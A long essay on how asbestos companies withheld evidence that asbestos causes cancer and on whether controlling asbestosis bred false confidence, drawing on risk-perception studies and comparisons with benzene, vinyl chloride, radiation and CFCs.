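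Gardner knew the experiment was weak and asked the National Cancer Institute to fund a better one. According to the podcast notes, he also suggested leaving cancer out of the 1943 report. If so, the first decision to withhold the result was partly due to a scientist's own caution.

The companies' part is clearer after Gardner's death in 1946. Kenneth Lynch, who had reported the first lung cancer in an asbestos worker in 1935, advised the laboratory to publish Gardner's manuscript unchanged. But in October 1948 one reader of the draft told Vandiver Brown, Johns Manville's chief attorney, that the report belonged to those who had paid for the work, and wanted the whole paragraph on tumours deleted because the experiments were inconclusive. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, then prepared a shorter version with two colleagues. Their June 1950 draft, *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis* (Vorwald,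 Durkan and Pratt, 1950), was limited to asbestosis in animals. The paper published in 1951 repeated many of Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but omitted the tumours.

It was fair to call results from 11 mice "inconclusive", but a larger experiment makes it possible to tell scientific caution from concealment. Gardner had designed it before he died, and the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which represented the Canadian mines, sponsored it from 1951. In this experiment, 179 mice breathed chrysotile and 181 did not. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice (about 17) had lung tumours, compared with 5.5% of the others (about 10), a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the time all the mice had died, however, the exposed group's risk was 5.7 times as high.

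The mice had breathed about 5 million particles per cubic foot, the American exposure limit for asbestos. That limit was meant to prevent asbestosis, so the experiment tested whether it would also prevent cancer in mice. Vorwald took the slides with him when he left for another job. Schepers says he gave Vorwald the final figures and urged him to publish them, but Vorwald never did. Schepers also says Vorwald served as an expert for the asbestos industry in lawsuits for almost three decades.

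Saranac also missed cancer because one of its studies was poorly suited to detecting it, which had nothing to do with secrecy. Between 1946 and 1951, the laboratory tested Kaylo, an insulation material containing 15% asbestos, for the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. The company wanted to know whether the dust was harmful, and Gardner had planned the study to find the earliest sign of damage. Researchers killed some animals every three months, which left very few alive at the end, when cancer was most likely to appear. They also tested whether the dust made tuberculosis worse, because tuberculosis was still a major concern. Schepers and his colleagues published the results in 1955.

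### Eleven cancers from Quebec

Schepers first saw the laboratory's files in 1949, after the South African government sent him to find out whether chrysotile caused cancer. He found slides of Gardner's mice and a file on Quebec asbestos workers that included nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's chief attorney, later told him that he had carried the material to Gardner by hand, in confidence, between 1944 and 1946. Sabourin was collecting cases because workers had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer.

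Schepers then visited Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, the doctors who looked after the Quebec workforce. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees and did not think Quebec asbestos was responsible. They had never heard of the 11 cases at Saranac, because they treated current employees, while Sabourin, the industry's lawyer, collected cancer cases among men who had left.

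Schepers added the two sets together and thought 17 cancers was a large number for such a small workforce. The total is hard to interpret because nobody had counted the former employees, who accounted for most of the cases, but it gave the industry a reason to count them. According to Schepers, Vorwald instead scolded him for talking, and the slides of the mice with cancer disappeared from the files. Brown asked him to withdraw his report to the South African government, then flew to South Africa to try to get it back.

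Much of this rests on Schepers's memory, which he wrote down more than forty years later. He also made at least one clear mistake: he wrote that Merewether had reported about 230 cancers in asbestos workers, but Merewether had reported 31. But Tweedale and McCulloch also conclude that the Canadian industry identified mesothelioma and lung cancer in its miners in the late 1940s and suppressed the evidence. They rely partly on the work of Barry Castleman, a historian of asbestos who has often testified for people suing the industry.

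The two mesotheliomas are the best evidence that a company had information about that disease before 1960 and withheld it. They were probably the same two cases that Cartier mentioned and discounted in 1952. If so, the company kept them private for only about six to eight years. Concealment delayed the information, but it was useless once public because of the belief that asbestosis was the test of harmful exposure.

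The lung cancer risk stayed hidden for longer. The Industrial Hygiene Foundation's *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (1957) went to the mining association as a private report. According to Schepers, the version that Braun and Truan published the next year counted 19 lung cancers, all in working miners. By then, he says, Saranac's file on Quebec had grown to more than 70 cases. He thought Braun and Truan probably did not know about these cases, and that Sabourin and Vorwald had no reason to tell them. Researchers could publish an honest count that was far too low, because the companies controlled access to the other cases.

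### Turner Brothers and lung cancer

Turner & Newall, the owner of Turner Brothers, had seen Gardner's findings too. Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001), a book review by Morris Greenberg, reports that the firm showed Gardner's uncensored report to its head of research. He was not a specialist, but he told the management that a link between asbestos and lung cancer was quite plausible, since he knew of several cases among employees. Turner Brothers had therefore already heard of the problem when it tried to stop Doll's paper in 1955.

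The attempt failed, and it could not have kept the link between asbestos and cancer secret. In 1938 the International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, had published an encyclopedia supplement with a chapter on asbestos. According to *Global Asbestos Disaster*, this was the organization's first document to mention cancer in connection with asbestos. Germany was compensating some workers for the cancer by 1943, and Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories published Merewether's count in 1949. Doll's paper added a measure of how large the risk was. Without it, officials could have gone on treating the cancer as an occasional complication of asbestosis.

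Not everyone who worked at Turner & Newall shared the company's later optimism. Bill Kerns, who succeeded Knox as medical officer, resigned in 1965 because the dust in the factories appalled him. Knox and his colleagues published their hopeful study of Rochdale the same year.

### South Africa after 1960

After a public 1960 paper linked mesothelioma to asbestos, nobody could conceal the link, but companies and officials could still conceal how many people were ill. The Pneumoconiosis Research Unit, where Wagner had worked, later investigated the asbestos district. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, Ian Webster wrote in a confidential report of 30 April 1962 that he had found "an alarmingly high" number of mesotheliomas among people who lived or had lived in the north-western Cape, and evidence that asbestos dust was the cause. He urged the industry and the Department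 of Mining to act immediately.

Webster also found that the risk of asbestosis in the mining areas was extremely high. Companies in Britain could cite the decline of severe asbestosis in factories as progress, but the South African mines had made none. Attention to asbestosis cannot explain inaction there, because neither disease was under control.

McCulloch and Tweedale (2004) argue in *Double Standards* that by the 1960s the leading British asbestos companies understood asbestos disease well but failed to apply that knowledge at their South African mines. On this account, better science would not have protected the miners, because the companies were already ignoring what they knew.

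### The campaigns of the 1970s

Once the link with mesothelioma was public, the industry concentrated on arguing that chrysotile (white asbestos) was different. In April 1968 Turner & Newall assured a worried purchaser that its products contained white asbestos, which "has not been similarly implicated". Tweedale and McCulloch contrast this with an international meeting in New York four years earlier, where scientists had refused to accept that crocidolite (blue asbestos) was the only type involved.

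American companies set up the Asbestos Information Association at Johns Manville's headquarters in December 1970. By the following year it had a budget of almost $300,000 to monitor medical papers and conferences and decide how to respond. A March 1973 list of discussion items included smearing Irving Selikoff, whose studies of insulation workers had done the industry the most damage. The association would then "start to tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers".

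The Quebec mining association had more to lose, because Canada supplied about 40% of the world's chrysotile and by the mid-1960s its shipments were worth over $160 million a year. By 1972 the association had spent more than $2 million on research, mostly on Corbett McDonald's team at McGill University. McDonald denied that the institute behind his work was an industry initiative, but the association's own papers contradict him. His study nevertheless reported mesotheliomas among the miners.

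In confidential papers from 1968 to 1973, the association accepted that the three types of asbestos "are in the same boat" and that chrysotile too could cause cancer in some circumstances. In public, it argued that Quebec's miners were healthier than American insulators because the mines used asbestos responsibly and because the miners breathed pure chrysotile while insulators breathed a mixture. The second argument has some scientific support, since amphiboles are much more likely than chrysotile to cause mesothelioma. But the association deceived the public by presenting chrysotile as safe when it was only less dangerous.

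In 1976, the British asbestos industry told the government's Advisory Committee on Asbestos that firms could go on using chrysotile and amosite as long as dust stayed below certain limits. The government accepted that chrysotile "rarely caused mesothelioma". The same year, a working group at the WHO's cancer agency concluded that all forms of asbestos caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, and that it could not name a safe level of exposure.

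Critics of the industry could reach a similar view from published evidence. Nancy Tait's husband, a telephone engineer, had died of mesothelioma after indirect exposure at work. She reviewed the evidence, attacked the claim that only the amphiboles were dangerous, and founded a society to help other victims. Since a private citizen could work this out from the medical literature, a government could not plead by the mid-1970s that the evidence had been hidden from it.

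### What the historians disagree about

The historical literature offers three competing explanations. One, argued by the epidemiologist David Lilienfeld in *The Silence* (1991), is that the industry suppressed early research on asbestos and cancer. Castleman makes a similar case from company documents, and Tweedale reaches much the same conclusion about Turner & Newall. He writes in *Magic mineral to killer dust* (2001), as quoted in Kazan-Allen's *T&N Exposed*, that the company "sought to suppress research linking asbestos and cancer". He also accuses it of opposing the dust and medical schemes and failing to warn customers.

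Bartrip accuses other historians of hindsight and puts more weight on what people could reasonably have known. In the 1930s asbestos seemed to be one of several industrial hazards that sensible precautions could control, and he sees no reason to doubt that this belief was "sincerely held" then and long afterwards. His view is close to the idea that asbestosis masked the cancers.

Bartrip's argument is convincing for 1931, the main subject of his article, but less so for the 1940s and 1950s. In 1949 Schepers connected the evidence from mice with the Quebec cases without hindsight, and by his account the industry's lawyers understood exactly why that mattered. We also can't infer much about companies from evidence that inspectors were sincere, because the companies had information the inspectors lacked.

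Enterline offered a third explanation in *Changing attitudes and opinions regarding asbestos and cancer 1934–1965*, published in 1991. He attributed the slow acceptance of the link largely to how American experts judged evidence. They gave little weight to foreign research, especially German research during and after the war, and preferred studies of whole workforces to reports of individual patients. The article drew letters from Ehrlich and Myers (1992) in Cape Town and from Corn and Corn (1993). In another exchange that year, David Egilman and Harriet Hardy argued that the industry had manipulated the early animal research, and Enterline defended his view that the mouse tumours were benign.

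Expert opinion did move slowly, and Enterline's reasons fit the neglect of Nordmann, Wedler and Weiss. But experts formed that opinion partly from the evidence that companies had allowed into print. According to Schepers, Enterline thought scientists should not accept that chrysotile caused cancer without published animal experiments. Saranac had run two animal experiments, and the second had given a strong positive result. An expert who doubted the link in 1955 because no published American animal study had confirmed it could have been honest but misled.

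Publishing the Saranac results might not have changed policy quickly. Nordmann and Sorge had already produced lung tumours in mice with chrysotile, and Lynch and his colleagues published another mouse study in 1957, reporting many tumours without saying whether they were malignant. Governments had been slow to act even on human evidence, including Doll's. But the second Saranac study would have been harder to ignore than Gardner's 11 mice, because it was larger, had a control group and tested the legal exposure limit of several American states.

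Much of the evidence in this debate came to light only because American courts ordered companies to hand over their files, as Tweedale and Hansen explain. Lawsuits are more likely to uncover incriminating letters than evidence of routine ignorance, but the Turner & Newall archive is large enough to show a good deal of both.

Some of the historians had financial ties as well. Bartrip confirmed to Kazan-Allen, who campaigns against asbestos, that Turner & Newall had paid him directly during a year's leave in which he wrote a book on the subject. He did not mention the company's support in his 1998 article and disclosed it only in a later reply to his critics. McCulloch declared that he had been a consultant for the claimants' lawyers in *Lubbe v Cape plc*, a case against a British asbestos company. Tweedale declared no competing interests, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, funded his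 research. These payments are a reason to check each historian's claims against the documents, but they do not show who is right.

### How control of asbestosis became a defence of asbestos

Concealment and masking can both be part of the explanation, because they can affect different people. A company that hides evidence of cancer has noticed it, but others may not have. Brown and Sabourin knew about the cancers at Saranac, while British inspectors such as Merewether almost certainly did not. The inspectors could believe in dust control partly because companies kept contrary evidence from them.

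The Saranac results were particularly important because they separated cancer from asbestosis. Gardner's mice had tumours without scarring, and the later mice developed tumours in air that met a limit based on asbestosis. If doctors had seen both results, they would have had more reason to doubt that preventing asbestosis would prevent cancer. Schepers tried to test this in rats. He exposed some to chrysotile for six months and to beryllium sulphate, which was known to cause lung cancer, for another six. He killed all the rats at 18 months, before asbestosis could develop, so any increase in cancers from chrysotile would have occurred without scarring. But each dust interfered with the effects of the other, and the experiment was inconclusive.

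The companies could also leave cancer out respectably by writing only about asbestosis. A paper on "experimental studies of asbestosis" could omit tumours without saying anything false, and readers had no reason to suspect that the mice had developed any. The companies would have had to lie to leave tumours out of a report that claimed to cover every effect of asbestos.

From the 1960s the industry used the old dust rules to argue for keeping asbestos on sale. It claimed that asbestos was safe if people took proper precautions, a position it called "controlled use". The claim was persuasive because severe asbestosis had declined in British factories, but companies also applied it to cancers, for which they had no comparable evidence.

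The argument continued after the British asbestos industry had ended. In 1986 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on asbestos as a compromise between governments and companies that wanted to keep using asbestos and those that wanted strict measures to end its use. *Global Asbestos Disaster* reports that defenders of asbestos later took the phrase "safe use of asbestos" out of context and used it against the convention's original purpose. According to *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, the industry was still promoting "safe use" of chrysotile in the 2020s and had prevented bans in several countries.

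## Whether attention to a known danger breeds false confidence

The companies that promoted "controlled use" of asbestos assumed that precautions developed against asbestosis would also protect against the cancers asbestos causes. This may be an example of a general mistake, in which people who have learned to control one harm from a hazard believe they understand the whole hazard. Psychological experiments and the histories of other hazards give this idea some support, but they also provide good evidence for the opposite view, that knowing about one harm prompts people to look for others.

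### When solving one problem hides another

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) draws on case studies of asbestos and many other hazards. It classes mesothelioma before 1959 as a case of ignorance, like the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer before 1974. The agency attributes some of this ignorance to blind spots, two of which concern the influence of an earlier harm.

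People can overlook a remaining danger when they adopt a new practice and assume it has solved the old problem. Asbestos manufacturers made this assumption each time they reduced the dust. The European Environment Agency adds that some early asbestos substitutes were other minerals with fibres of similar size, which turned out to carry similar, though much lower, risks.

Tall smokestacks are an example from outside asbestos. In the 1950s, air pollution caused serious outbreaks of respiratory illness in European cities. Taller smokestacks and smokeless fuel improved the local air, but the stacks also sent acid gases farther away, and Sweden seemed to suffer most. The agency suggests that the success in the cities may have discouraged people from looking at the damage elsewhere. It similarly argues that because the petrol additive MTBE seemed to offer a simple way to replace lead, people more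 readily overlooked that it persists in groundwater and gives the water an unpleasant taste and smell.

These cases support the claim that success against a known harm creates confidence, but they differ from asbestos. The taller stacks moved the pollution and MTBE introduced a new pollutant, whereas cutting asbestos dust reduced exposure to the cause of both asbestosis and cancer.

The other blind spot can arise when one discipline discovers a harm first and its specialists dominate the standards that follow. According to the agency, doctors preoccupied with immediate effects strongly influenced the standards for asbestos and radiation, and long-term effects received less attention. Specialists in engines and air pollution assessed MTBE, although information about its effects on water was available.

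The agency's example of BSE, or "mad cow disease", shows that the choice of experts can matter more than the known disease. Britain and the United States both knew about scrapie, a related disease of sheep, but only the United States treated it as a warning about human health. People there had taken a possible link between scrapie and a fatal human brain disease seriously since the 1970s, and the government had banned infected animals from the food chain. British veterinary officials thought the chance that people could catch BSE was acceptably slight.

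The argument that expertise in one danger can blind people to another bears on the claim that asbestosis drew research away from cancer. It fits the exposure limits, which hygienists calculated from asbestosis. But it fits the discovery of mesothelioma poorly, because Wagner worked at a unit for lung diseases caused by dust, where such blindness should have been greatest.

The agency also chose its cases to learn from late responses, so they are mostly failures. It did not collect cases in which people controlled the known harm and no other appeared, or in which finding one harm quickly led people to another. Its examples show that success against one harm can hide another, but not how often this happens.

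### What a list leaves out

Engineers estimate the risks of complex systems with fault trees, diagrams that group the ways a system can fail into branches. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete (*Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each branch would cause. One group saw six named branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three named branches and "all other problems". They told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

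If students who saw a shorter tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added the missing share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for the students and for a group of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Share of failures attributed to | Students, full tree (93) | Students, short tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, short tree (16) |
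|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown | 38.1% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8% | – | 44.1% |

The students moved only about 6 of the missing 39 percentage points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could still see. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They put "all other problems" at 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%.

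Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 16 of the missing 38 points to "all other problems", a much larger share than the students moved. Experience may have helped, although the groups of mechanics were small. Even so, their figure for that category was less than half what it should have been.

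A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shorter tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This is the closest the research comes to showing false confidence, because a shorter list of dangers made the total danger look smaller.

The experiment supports the claim about confidence, but only for dangers that people already know about. The students knew that cars have ignition systems and only had to remember them, whereas mesothelioma was not a known danger that people in 1950 forgot to list. Lung cancer is a better parallel, because the hygienists who proposed the British limit of 1968 knew about it and still left it out.

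There was also no comparison group that was shown no causes. People who see three causes may overlook others, but they might overlook even more if they saw none. To show that knowing about one danger makes people worse at thinking of others, researchers would have to compare people who had been told of a danger with people who had not.

### Support theory and its exceptions

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, rather than an alternative A, depends on how much evidence, or support, each description brings to mind:

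P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is the strength of support. The central inequality compares a general description of H with one that divides it into separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Naming the possibilities can therefore increase their support but never reduce it. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether an asbestos worker's breathlessness comes from asbestosis, with a support of 6, or "something else", with a support of 2. The doctor would give "something else" a probability of 2/8, or 25%. If the second description instead read "lung cancer, heart disease or something else", its support might rise to 4 and its probability to 4/10, or 40%, although nothing about the patient had changed.

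Doctors make judgements of this kind. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now divided between the three added conditions and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The estimated probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

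Another of their experiments is more relevant to the claim about research because it concerned a decision to investigate. They described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students in Toronto and told them that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students given only sinusitis, a mild and familiar condition, as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who were also given four more serious conditions.

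People might trust a list because they assume that its writer included the most likely possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they found a similar effect when doctors knew that their colleagues were assessing different outcomes. They asked each of 52 experienced doctors how likely a heart attack patient was to die in one of four periods, which together covered his whole future. The average answers should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. In practice, it may not matter much why people trust a list. A manager who read the British rules of 1931 could reasonably have assumed that they named the most dangerous jobs, and would still have overlooked the laggers.

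Other psychologists have failed to find the effect. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 British and American students. One question described a cheerful eight-year-old girl who loved her stuffed animals and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pet. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56% when the question named no example and 57% when it added a typical one, such as tarantulas, so there was no real increase. When the example was an unlikely one, such as horses, the average fell to 45%, and support theory does not allow for a fall.

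In earlier work, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause". They suggest that people judge a category by its typical members, so an unlikely example lowers their estimate. The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to a pair of opposites will add up to 100%, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that figure and proposed a revised theory.

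There is fairly good evidence that people neglect unnamed possibilities, but naming one does not reliably correct the neglect. In 1950, for example, adding "a very rare tumour of the pleura" to a list of asbestos diseases might have made the whole list sound less worrying.

### Confidence with half the information

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people with incomplete information feel less able to decide. They asked 1,261 American adults to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

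People who read only one side of the argument considered their information just as adequate as the control group considered theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with the control group's 65. About 88% of those who read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who read the case against.

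Some of the extra confidence may have come from hearing only one side. Three arguments that agree are more persuasive than six that conflict, so the result does not show that a shortage of facts makes people confident. Gehlbach and colleagues also acknowledge that participants could not have known anything was missing. This makes the result less surprising, but it also makes the participants more like the people who judged the danger of asbestos by asbestosis before 1960.

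The researchers were wrong about one prediction, that people would cling to their first recommendation after reading the other side. Most people kept it, but enough changed their minds that the groups ended up with about the same overall split as the control group. Participants' confidence also fell slightly. They had no stake in an imaginary school, which perhaps made it easier to change their minds. In 1968 Hilton Lewinsohn, the company doctor, expected mesothelioma to be no harder to control than asbestosis, even though he had already heard the evidence that slight exposure could cause mesothelioma.

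The study supports the claim about confidence and suggests that people can sincerely overestimate what they know. It does not test whether confidence comes from controlling a danger, because none of the participants had controlled one.

Research on floods comes closer to this. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who reported in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the loss they needed to worry about. Their experience of a real danger limited what they prepared for. But a larger flood is the same kind of danger, and the residents could easily have imagined it if they had tried, whereas cancer of the pleura is a different kind of harm from scarred lungs.

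Experts can be overconfident even when there is no earlier harm to distract them. Seven well-known geotechnical engineers estimated how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the ranges contained it. Overconfidence is common enough that finding it among asbestos experts doesn't show that attention to asbestosis caused it.

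### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford studied a related problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the true explanation. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted, even though those alternatives fit the evidence available at the time just as well. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least for fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly.

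Diagnosis by elimination can mislead when the true cause is not on the list. Suppose doctors consider three possible causes of an illness, give each a probability of 30%, and leave 10% for a cause nobody has thought of. New evidence rules out two of the three and fits the remaining known cause and the unknown one equally well. The known cause now has a probability of 30/40, or 75%, and the unknown cause has risen from 10% to 25%. Doctors who had assigned no probability to an unknown cause would be certain of the remaining known one, even when it was wrong.

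A South African physician who had ruled out pneumonia and heart failure could settle on tuberculosis of the pleura because mesothelioma was not among the diseases being considered. But ruling out alternatives can also lead to the right answer, as when Merewether showed that asbestos scarred the lungs by excluding workers who had breathed other dusts from his study.

Ruling out a known explanation makes an unknown one more likely, but preventing a known disease only increases the share of the remaining danger that comes from unknown diseases, without making them more likely. A factory that prevented asbestosis would be safer than before, but its owners could not conclude that it was safe.

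In 2011 the philosopher Michael Devitt replied to Stanford that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to how often present ones will fail. His reply is strong for medicine, where researchers who count deaths from every cause in a group of workers can find an excess without having imagined the disease responsible. The European Environment Agency notes that mortality studies of asbestos workers were recommended between 1898 and the 1920s and were well within the methods of the time. They would probably have revealed lung cancer earlier, but they would have found little mesothelioma until enough time had passed.

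### Benzene, vinyl chloride and radiation

Three other causes of cancer also had a different, earlier recognised harm. If asbestosis hid mesothelioma, their histories might show a similar delay.

| | Harm recognised first | Limit aimed at that harm | Cancer recognised later | Years from first harm to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Fatal anaemia, 1897 | 100 parts per million, US, 1946 | Leukaemia: first case 1928, risk measured in a workforce 1977 | 31 to first case, 80 to measured risk |
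| Vinyl chloride | Anaesthesia in animals, 1930 | 500 parts per million, US, in force until 1974 | A rare liver cancer, 1974 | 44 |
| Ionising radiation | Skin burns, 1896 | A hundredth of a skin-reddening dose per month, proposed 1925 | Skin cancer 1902, leukaemia 1911 | 6 to skin cancer, 15 to leukaemia |
| Asbestos | Asbestosis, measured in a workforce 1930 | 5 million particles per cubic foot, US, 1938 | Mesothelioma, 1960 | 30 |

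The intervals are only roughly comparable, because a single case report is much easier to produce than a measured risk, so the order of events is more informative. For benzene and radiation, doctors reported cancers before anyone proposed the limits. Vinyl chloride is the only case that resembles asbestos and mesothelioma, because a limit was in place before anyone had found the cancer in workers.

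Benzene is a solvent that damages the bone marrow, where blood cells form. The Swedish doctor C. G. Santesson described fatal anaemia in women who used it to make bicycle tyres, and two French doctors, Delore and Borgomano, reported leukaemia in a benzene worker in 1928. American hygienists nevertheless set their exposure limits to prevent anaemia and other poisoning of the blood, rather than leukaemia. The federal limit of 10 parts per million, adopted in 1971, had the same purpose. In 1977 Peter Infante and colleagues reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers at two Ohio factories. The government cut the limit to 1 part per million only in 1987, after the Supreme Court had struck down its first attempt.

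The history of benzene looks like that of asbestos and lung cancer, in which a limit based on an older disease stayed in place after evidence of cancer emerged. It supports the claims about continued use and confidence, though not everyone was confident. As early as 1948, a review for the American Petroleum Institute stated that the only absolutely safe concentration of benzene was zero. The industry continued to use benzene anyway, so the limit may have helped justify this without convincing everyone that benzene was safe.

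Regulators also concentrated on some sources of benzene and neglected others. The European Environment Agency points out that the most strictly controlled public exposures were not necessarily the largest, and that nobody warned people about benzene in petrol. Britain's asbestos rules similarly neglected laggers.

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. Early experiments showed that it could make animals unconscious, and the American exposure limit was high because it was meant mainly to prevent unconsciousness. During the 1960s doctors noticed that some PVC workers were losing bone from their fingertips. The Italian doctor P. L. Viola exposed rats to the gas to study the bone disease, and in 1970 he reported that they developed tumours. In January 1974 the company B. F. Goodrich announced that three workers at one factory in Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so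 rare that the cluster was hard to dismiss. By the end of the year the US government had issued a new limit of 1 part per million, down from 500.

Like the asbestos limits, the old limit for vinyl chloride allowed a cancer that nobody had considered when the limit was set. But the vinyl chloride case is evidence against the claim that a known disease draws research away from others, because Viola found the tumours while studying a known disease.

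Users of X-rays suffered burns within months of the rays' discovery, and a skin cancer was reported in 1902 in a man who worked with them. Although doctors already knew that radiation could cause cancer, the physicist Arthur Mutscheller based the tolerance dose he proposed in 1925 on reddening of the skin. He and others thought that the body could repair the damage from smaller doses, much as hygienists later assumed that the lungs could cope with a little asbestos. In 1944 the American doctor Henry March reported that radiologists died of leukaemia far more often than other doctors.

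### The known harm as a warning

These histories also contain evidence against masking, because a known disease can lead researchers to an unforeseen one. Benzene was already known to damage the bone marrow, which gave doctors a reason to connect it with leukaemia, a cancer that starts there. Viola was investigating bone disease when he found tumours in his rats. In South Africa, Wagner suspected asbestos because the labourer's lungs showed asbestosis. A substance known to injure one tissue can evidently enter the body and do damage, so it is sensible to look for other effects.

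The European Environment Agency suggests that people could have treated the 1937 animal tests of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, as more of a warning. A known harm is useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it.

Masking also implies that people should find late harms faster when no earlier harm distracts them. CFCs provide a rough test. They came into use around 1930 as replacements for more hazardous substances, and people considered them relatively inert and benign. Chemists did not work out that CFCs could destroy ozone until 1974. A satellite later detected severe ozone loss over Antarctica, but its operators considered the results suspect and set them aside. Other scientists confirmed the ozone hole in 1985, largely by accident. The reputation of CFCs as almost harmless had reassured people at least as much as a controlled disease would have.

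The hormone drug DES is a closer comparison because it caused cancer. Doctors began prescribing it to prevent miscarriage in the 1940s and continued after trials published in 1953 showed that it did not work. In 1971 American doctors linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The link took about 25 years to find, even though no disease like asbestosis hid the cancer. DES and CFCs weaken the claim about research, since long delays can occur without masking. They don't disprove it, because mesothelioma takes longer to develop than the cancer from DES, and doctors might still have found it somewhat sooner without asbestosis.

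Attention to a danger can also make people more afraid. Slovic and colleagues explain that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so people may judge it more probable regardless of the evidence. In the 1970s, leading geneticists drew attention to the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. The public at first praised them for acting responsibly, then grew alarmed as the debate produced more and more frightening scenarios. Talking about a danger seems to increase concern, and people seem to be reassured when someone claims to have brought it under control. That fits asbestos, where officials grew more relaxed as asbestosis appeared to decline.

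The best argument for acting on a known harm is that reducing exposure can also prevent harms nobody has foreseen. There is unusually good evidence for this from British radiologists. In 1921 a British committee issued advice on protection from X-rays and radium, mainly because of skin injuries and fatal blood disorders. Berrington, Darby, Weiss and Doll reported in 2001 that radiologists who had joined a professional society before 1921 had about 75% more cancer deaths than doctors in general. Those who joined later had 4% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, radiologists who had joined after 1920 and been members for over forty years still had 41% more cancer deaths than expected. Those who joined after 1954 showed no sign of an excess.

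Skin cancer was already a known danger in 1921, so some of the cancers avoided had been foreseen. But radiologists had much less reason to expect cancers deep in the body, and shielding against burns also reduced the dose to internal organs. The British dust rules should have worked the same way, and recruits to Rochdale after 1933 probably did face less danger than earlier workers. If mesothelioma risk is roughly proportional to exposure, a rule that halves the dust also roughly halves the risk, even if the people who wrote it didn't know about the disease.

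Making work safer for each worker may not reduce the national number of cases if asbestos use grows. British asbestos imports rose more than sevenfold between 1931 and 1957. If the number of people exposed had grown as fast, average exposure would have had to fall to less than a seventh of its earlier level just to keep the expected number of mesotheliomas from rising. Slovic and colleagues describe the same effect with floods. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also gave people a false sense of security and encouraged building on the flood plain. Damage from each flood rose so much that the average yearly loss was greater than before.

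The flood evidence is the closest parallel to the claim that controlling a danger justifies continued use. Levees encouraged people to build behind them, but asbestos use was already growing before the British rules of 1931 and also grew in countries with weaker rules. To show that the British rules had the same effect as levees, historians would need to find builders or manufacturers who used more asbestos because they thought the rules had made it safe.

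In the 1950s the International Commission on Radiological Protection dealt more directly with the growing use of radiation. X-rays had spread to uses such as fitting children's shoes and removing unwanted hair. The commission developed a justification principle, which required people to show that a use of radiation was worthwhile before exposing anyone. Ending a pointless use prevents every harm it might cause, including those nobody has discovered yet. The European Environment Agency calls this a rare example of its kind, but adds that a large proportion of medical X-rays were still of doubtful clinical use decades later.

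## Named and unnamed risks in AI risk management

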